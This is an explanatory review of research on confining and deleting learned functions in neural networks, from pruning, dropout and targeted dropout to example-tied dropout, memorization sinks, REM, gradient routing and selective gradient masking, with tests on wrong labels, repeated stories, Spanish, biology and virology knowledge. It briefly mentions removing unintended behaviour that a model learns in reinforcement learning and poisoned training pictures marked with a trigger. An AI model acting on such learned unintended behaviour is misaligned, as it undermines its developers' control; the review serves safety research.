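In one experiment, an image classifier had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. A fast way to do this is to train the network briefly on only the other nine classes. This worked poorly in the dense network but much better when more than 90% of the weights were zero. At 99%, part of the improvement in forgetting came with lower accuracy on the remaining classes.

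Jia and colleagues also analyzed a method that unlearns data by reversing training on it. They derived a limit on how far the resulting weights can be from those of a retrained network. The limit gets tighter as more weights are pruned, partly because fewer weights contribute to the distance. If 100 weights are each wrong by 0.1, their Euclidean distance from the right values is 1. If only four remain, the distance is 0.2, even though each is as wrong as before.

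The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the formula, but they concern the influence of training data, not the number of units that serve a function. They measured the network's accuracy and tested for signs that it had seen the forgotten examples. A network could pass both tests and still have several units that serve the same function. Giving the pruned and retrained networks the same further training would be a better check for leftover knowledge.

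### Sparse activity and two kinds of noise

Dropout can make activity sparser. Srivastava and colleagues found that fewer hidden units were highly active in a digit network trained with dropout than in one trained without it, even though neither had a penalty on activity. But sparsely active units can still duplicate one another. If five units out of 100 respond to an image, they may each detect a different feature or all detect the same one.

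Limiting activity could remove duplicate units but leave backups in place. Duplicates are active together, so each one adds to the total activity. A backup that outputs 0 until another unit fails adds nothing before then, although its weights would still count towards a limit on non-zero weights.

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that a different kind of noise, random noise added to the inputs, favours both sparse activity and specialization. They trained networks to reconstruct images, given as pixels or as numerical summaries, from noisy versions. With more noise, fewer of the 10,000 hidden neurons responded to any one image. In the networks trained on pixels, many neurons came to detect edges or small spots, and their activity was only weakly correlated.

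Copying a unit averages out dropout noise but not input noise. Suppose r identical units each contribute 1/r of a signal. Dropout affects each unit independently, so the variance of the total error falls to λ/r. Input noise reaches all the units together. If it raises the input by 0.2, each unit's contribution rises by 0.2/r, and the total rises by 0.2 however many units there are. Copies don't reduce this error, so under input noise alone, even a tiny penalty per unit makes a single unit the best choice.

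Bricken and colleagues' derivation for ReLU networks has a similar term for the interaction between the noise of two neurons when both are active. Its size depends on how similar their incoming weights are. Training can reduce it by giving the neurons different features to detect and keeping them silent the rest of the time.

The results in deeper networks were mixed. In small GPT-2 models, noise in front of each MLP block reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. The models stayed sparse after the researchers removed the noise, with no significant loss of performance. In AlexNet, however, accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, and the sparsity came from neurons that never responded to any input. When another network had noise only in its later layers, its earlier layers learned to produce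 outputs so large that the noise had little effect.

Bricken and colleagues judged specialization by what the neurons responded to, which may not match the effect of deleting them. The same problem arises with Rossigneux and Haroun's own method, which limits activity directly by keeping only the module with the strongest response active on each image. Extra training terms encourage a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules overall. This raised the information the winning module gives about the class from 0.036 to 0.649 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

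Rossigneux and Haroun then ablated each module and compared how much accuracy fell on the classes that mostly used it and on other classes. In one layer, the drops were 22.4 and 11.4 points with the limit, and 32.2 and 21.6 points in an ordinary network, so the gap was about 11 points in both. In the next layer, the gap was 18 points with the limit and 7 without it. The limit made the modules' responses much more specialized in both layers, but made the effects of ablating them clearly more specialized in only one.

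The modules also had to work alone during training. When all of them stayed active and only the extra training terms encouraged competition, they still came to favour particular classes, but the network performed worse when only one module was used at a time. Each module contains many neurons, and even the full method does not prevent them from duplicating one another.

### Training for the loss of chosen weights

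Ordinary dropout prepares a network for random losses. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, wanted to prepare it for a particular deletion, in this case the removal of its smallest weights or units to save computation. Their method works as follows:

1. At each training step, rank the weights or units in a layer by size. A unit's size is the square root of the sum of its squared incoming weights.
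2. Mark a fixed share of the smallest ones as candidates, for example half.
3. Switch each candidate off with a certain probability, for example 0.5, and train the rest as usual.
4. After training, permanently delete the smallest ones.

The ranking can change during training, so a small weight can still grow if it becomes useful.

Suppose a network averages the outputs of two subnetworks that each compute the right answer. Ordinary dropout favours keeping both, but targeted dropout disturbs only the smaller one. Since the larger one can produce the answer alone, training can reduce the error by shrinking the smaller one's contribution to zero.

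Gomez and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-32, an image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The table shows the network's accuracy after they deleted its smallest units.

| Units deleted | No dropout | Ordinary dropout, rate 0.25 | Targeted dropout, smallest half at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 67.5% | 92.0% |
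| 30% | 59.9% | 13.5% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 10.0% | 88.4% |
| 60% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 26.6% |

Targeted dropout protected the network until deletions exceeded the half that training had prepared it to lose. The method also helped a translation Transformer, though less. Deleting 70% of its weights lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 26.0 to 8.9 without targeted dropout and from 26.5 to 24.1 with it.

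The result for ordinary dropout is harder to explain. Although the network had trained with a quarter of its units missing at random, losing the smallest tenth did far more damage than in the network trained without dropout. Proca and colleagues found the opposite in their tiny networks.

Training with dropout didn't make this network robust to a systematic deletion. One possible reason, suggested by the linear theory, is that dropout makes units equally important, so there may be no useless small units to delete. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network should have tolerated the loss of any tenth of its units. Another possible reason is that dropout usually scales up the surviving units and pruning doesn't, so the later layers would have received weaker input than they did in training.

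Targeted dropout concentrates what the network does in the units with larger weights. Because it ranks units by weight size rather than by function, those units can still share functions in any way. The method therefore makes the network smaller without making any one ability easier to remove.

### When one copy is best

The calculation of λ/r + cr assumed that the network has to perform the function in full. In practice, training can also weaken a function or give it up. If r units together contribute t instead of 1, the squared error is (1 − t)² and the dropout penalty is λt²/r. Choosing the best t and adding the cost of the units gives a total of

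λ/(r + λ) + cr.

With no units, the total is 1, which is the error from not performing the function at all. Comparing the totals for zero, one and two units gives the following ranges of c.

| Drop rate | Copies are best | One unit is best | Giving up the function is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

With light dropout, the network keeps exactly one unit for the function across a wide range of penalties. With heavy dropout, that range is much narrower, and a penalty strong enough to remove the last spare copy may be nearly strong enough to remove the function too.

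The ranges also grow with the square of the function's strength. Suppose the drop rate is 0.5, c is 0.3 and the network has three functions with strengths of 4, 1 and 0.5, each with its own units. In the best arrangement, the limit reduces the strongest function to six units, leaves the middle one with a single unit and no redundancy, and eliminates the weakest.

A limit on the total number of units or weights doesn't set a fixed penalty like c. The effective penalty depends on how many functions have to share those units or weights. This may be why it helps to limit weights without limiting width. Gao and colleagues found that allowing fewer non-zero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. The extra width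 lets functions use separate units, while every copy still uses some of the limited weights.

No single limit on width, weights or activity is likely to leave exactly one copy of every function. To make one ability removable, a developer would need to restrict where that ability can develop, while allowing redundancy in the rest of the network.

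## Training methods that assign functions to chosen units

Dropout turns units off at random. If a developer instead chooses the units in advance, so that the same ones are on every time a particular example appears, training can reduce redundancy instead of increasing it. What the network learns from that example can then become concentrated in units the developer chose, so the developer can remove it without searching for where it is stored.

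Ordinary training may also concentrate a function, but not in a predictable place. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy model in which three attention heads learn three features. If the starting weights are small enough, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. Each head is equally likely for each feature, so the probability that all three features end up in separate heads is only 2 in 9.

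### Random and fixed masks

A mask is the list of units that are on for an example. Suppose the outputs of four units add up to a network's score for the label "1", and each unit, when on, gives the same output for three training pictures of the digit 7. Picture A is mislabeled "1", so its target score is 1. Pictures B and C are labeled correctly, so their target scores are 0.

Under ordinary dropout, every unit is on equally often for each picture. Training on A raises the units' outputs, training on B and C lowers them, and all four units end up with the same balance between the two effects. The network can learn A's label only from a detail that sets A apart, such as a smudge. Since any unit may be dropped, dropout favors spreading the response to the smudge evenly over all four. Deleting one unit then removes only a quarter of the response.

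Now fix the masks as follows.

| Picture | Units on | Required score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2 and 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 0 |

To get C right, the outputs of units 1 and 2 must add up to 0. Unit 3 must then output 1 and unit 4 must output 0, so unit 3 alone stores the wrong label. Deleting unit 3 gives A the same score as the other sevens and changes nothing for B and C.

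This works perfectly only because the smudge isn't part of the units' input. If it were, units 1 and 2 might learn to respond to it too, since they are also on for A. If units 1, 2 and 3 learned it equally, deleting unit 3 would remove only a third of the response. How well a fixed mask concentrates a function therefore depends on how much of that function the shared units learn and retain.

### Wrong labels in image classifiers

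In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied image classifiers that had memorized wrong labels. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels at random. For each picture they tested, they then zeroed the most important neurons one by one until the network's answer changed. (In most layers, a "neuron" was a whole feature map.) This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones.

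But most layers were individually redundant. The researchers reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled pictures. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels, because the other layers still held enough information to produce them.

The researchers then developed example-tied dropout, which keeps a fixed share of the neurons in each layer, the generalization neurons, always on. Each picture also gets its own small random set of memorization neurons, which are on whenever that picture comes up in training. At test time, the researchers switched off all the memorization neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step.

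| Dataset | Correctly labeled training pictures | Mislabeled training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Accuracy on mislabeled pictures is the share to which the network gives the wrong label it was taught. It was 3.1%, well below chance, so the network had almost entirely stopped giving those labels. The main drawback was that accuracy on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 9 points. Most of the pictures it now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, or had wrong labels in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorized them too.

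The size of the shared part matters. When Maini and colleagues raised the share of generalization neurons from 10% to 60%, accuracy on correctly labeled pictures rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but accuracy on the wrong labels also rose, from 2.8% to 6.9%.

A network trained with standard dropout learned 99.5% of the wrong labels, so random masks didn't prevent memorization. The researchers switched off the memorization neurons in the example-tied network but left the standard network whole, so their comparison gives little evidence about how much harder wrong labels are to remove from the standard network. To measure that, they would have had to search the standard network for the responsible neurons and delete those too.

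### Repeated text in language models

Language models memorize text they see many times. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, used fixed masks to collect this memorization in chosen neurons. In their main experiment, 70% of the MLP neurons were always on and the other 30% formed a pool. Each text's ID number determined which 30% of the pool was on, so a repeated text always used the same pool neurons. There were far more texts than pool neurons, so different texts had to share neurons.

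They trained a model with about 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. When they trained with fixed masks and then removed the pool, the loss on those stories was about two thirds as high as in a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons still held roughly a third of the reduction in loss that memorization gives. On new stories, the model did about as well as one with ordinary training, and better than one that never saw the repeated stories.

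The shared neurons had memorized more of the repeated stories earlier in training. With the pool removed, the loss on those stories began to rise again late in training, even though the model was still seeing them. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which a model learns a story when it appears and partly forgets it while training on others. Neurons that are off for most other texts are protected from this forgetting.

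For example, suppose a story comes up once every 40 steps. Each time, every active neuron's record of it grows by 1. Each of the 39 texts in between reduces that record by 0.02 in the neurons active for that text. A shared neuron, which is active for every text, loses 0.78 and keeps 0.22. A pool neuron that is active for 30% of the other texts loses about 0.23 and keeps about 0.77. As the pool neurons get better at predicting the story, the shared neurons also have less error to learn from.

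The same account explains why the method broke down when 70% of the pool was active for each text, since the pool neurons then had much less protection. The method also needs consistent IDs. Giving repeated stories a wrong ID 10% of the time did little harm, but at 50% the pool isolated memorization much less well.

In larger tests, the researchers trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. Removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. This reduction is useful, but a developer who needs to remove the text completely couldn't rely on it.

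### Functions that many examples share

Tying each example to its own units isolates only what is specific to that example. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) tested example-tied dropout on image classifiers after adding a small mark to some training pictures and giving all of those pictures the same wrong label. Because many pictures shared the mark, the generalization neurons learned to associate it with the wrong label, and switching off the memorization neurons didn't remove that association.

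A model learns to write code from thousands of documents, so this ability is more like the mark than like a single wrong label. To isolate it, a developer would have to identify those documents and send them all to the same units.

REM does something similar after ordinary training, to remove the effects of corrupted data when the developer has found only some of it:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to the finished network.
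2. Train the original neurons to stop giving the wrong labels on the known corrupted pictures.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data. The known corrupted pictures share one set of new neurons, while every other picture gets a random set. Keep training the original neurons against the known corruptions.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, delete the new neurons.

In one test, the developers knew about half of the marked pictures. Before REM, the original neurons gave the wrong label on 99% of all marked pictures. Afterward, they did so on about 10%, the same as chance.

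The new neurons' contribution is less clear. Across three kinds of corruption and ten levels of discovery, the untreated network gave the right label on 35% of corrupted pictures. Example-tied dropout alone raised this to 57%, and REM raised it to 81%. A version of REM that trained the original neurons against the corruptions but didn't redirect anything reached 77%. Most of the improvement therefore came from steps other than redirection, although Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential. The other steps train the network not to give certain answers, which can hide a function instead of removing it.

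### Limiting which weights can learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left all the units on and controlled which weights could learn from which data. In one experiment, they added 64 neurons to each of five MLP layers in a 28-million-parameter language model. When the model trained on stories about trees and forests, the words most typical of those stories mainly updated the new neurons in these layers. The researchers then deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories.

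This worked even when the researchers labeled only some of the forest stories. The new neurons are on for every story, so they also help to predict unlabeled forest stories, which leaves less error for the original neurons to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Dropout has the opposite effect. When it removes a unit, the error that unit would have prevented returns and trains other units to do the same job.

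A comparison with a more rigid design supports this explanation. The researchers trained a model with one module for forest stories and another for everything else, with only one module active at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went to the general module, which learned about forests from them, so deleting the forest module removed the model's ability on forest stories only if every forest story had a label.

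When some labels were missing, gradient routing also removed the ability more thoroughly than data filtering, which trains a new model without the labeled stories. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust to this retraining.

Restricting where the network learns doesn't fully restrict where information ends up. Cloud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers. The digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A new decoder then redrew all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. When the two groups had separate decoders during training, the new decoder's average pixel error was 0.09 on the digits 0 to 4, almost as low as the 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9.

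The last 16 numbers could describe digits they had never been trained on, presumably because all digits share similar strokes. Adding penalties on the size of the 32 numbers and on correlations between the two halves raised the error on 0 to 4 to 0.33 and left the error on 5 to 9 at 0.07. Routing therefore also needed a limit on activity to stop one half from carrying information meant for the other.

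### Leakage and relearning

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the function they wanted to remove, and divided the training data into three groups:

- **Text labeled as unwanted** updates only the reserved units.
- **Text confidently labeled as safe** passes through the network with the reserved units off, so the other units learn to work without them.
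- **All other text** trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

To measure how much of the function leaks into other units, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

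Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabeled. It was also lower in larger models, though the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then trained it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model, which took 350 steps. A model that had never seen the articles labeled as biology took 325 steps, and one that had also never seen medicine, chemistry or environmental science took 350. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology after training took only 50 steps. The unlearning method used on it corrupts a model's internal representations.

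Relearning tests after ordinary pruning lacked a control like the filtered models, so this is good evidence that deletion left little biology knowledge in the model. But when the researchers compared models with equal general performance, the masked model at first relearned faster than the model trained without biology articles, and then the two converged. The researchers take this as a sign that the method erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

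Even before deletion, the masked model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Much of the success therefore came from keeping the model from learning biology well, rather than from storing a fully developed ability in a removable part of it.

A looser version let biology text update some of the shared weights. Before deletion, it matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computation. After deletion, it matched one trained with 12%, compared with 5% for filtering. A developer who wants both a capable model and a version without the ability would have to accept more leakage.

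### After the assigned units are gone

None of these studies measured self-repair with Rushing and Nanda's formula. But their results include any immediate compensation, because they tested the networks after deletion and let the remaining parts respond to it. If those parts had taken over producing the wrong CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on those labels wouldn't have fallen to 3.1%.

These tests don't show why part of a function sometimes survives. The shared neurons that still predict repeated stories may have held that information all along, or they may contribute more once the pool is removed. Measuring their direct effects with and without the pool would distinguish these two explanations.

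The studies did find the opposite problem, where the rest of the network depends on the deleted units. Ghosal and colleagues tried a form of gradient routing in which repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons and other stories updated only the other neurons. Removing the memorization neurons made the model worse on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on.

This happens because the memorization neurons are on for every text. Suppose they add 1 to a score that should be 3 on ordinary text. The other neurons then learn to supply 2, so removing the memorization neurons leaves a score of 2 instead of 3. This is a form of co-adaptation. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear network, deleting the memorization neurons doesn't recover the network that training without the memorized example would have produced.

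Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to chosen neurons in a 700-million-parameter model and saw similar damage when they deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. After 32 training steps on general text and a short retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The rest of the model compensated only after training, and it recovered general abilities more fully than virology.

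They also considered whether routing might teach the original neurons to lower the scores of routed words while the new neurons raise them. If so, deleting the new neurons would leave the suppression in place and make the ability look more thoroughly removed than it was. Their preliminary measurements on the forest stories suggest that this wasn't the main effect. The routed model did better on the routed words than a model that had never seen such stories, but worse on the other words in them.

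A network should depend less on the assigned units if it spends part of its training without them. Memorization Sinks keeps most of the pool off for any one text, and selective gradient masking turns the reserved units off on safe text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It adds one set of weights to keep and another to remove, and trains the model both with and without the removable set. When the developers detect unintended behavior, only the removable set learns from it, and its updates are doubled to make up for the blocked ones.

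Turning the assigned units off is safe only on data that doesn't need their function. If biology articles are mislabeled as safe, the other units have to predict them alone and will learn biology. Selective gradient masking therefore needs confident labels, but only for the small part of the data it treats as safe. In the Wikipedia experiment, that part was 10% of the articles not labeled as biology.

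### What the methods cost

The loss in ordinary performance varies with the method and the target. On general topics, Shilov and colleagues' model without biology did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the figure was 38%. Filtering only biology articles out of the training data gave 7% on those three subjects, and filtering out all four subjects gave 67%. Their method therefore kept more of the neighboring knowledge than the stricter filter did, but far from all of it.

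When Cloud and colleagues used the earlier form of gradient routing, routing more text did more damage to the model's performance on other stories. The version that Ghosal and colleagues tried performed worse than ordinary training even before they removed any neurons. Memorization Sinks reduced performance only slightly in their larger models but more in smaller ones, which have less capacity to set aside. Example-tied dropout improved accuracy on new pictures when 10% of the labels were wrong. But in tests by Schoepf and colleagues, which had only 1,000 corrupted pictures, it lowered that accuracy from 89.9% to 88.0%.

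The methods also need different information. Memorization Sinks only requires detecting repeated texts, which a computer can do by comparing the words. Removing knowledge of biology requires someone to decide what counts as biology, and removing the ability to write code would require a similar decision about every kind of text that teaches it. All these methods except REM require the developer to make such choices before training, so they can't remove an ability that nobody thought to isolate.
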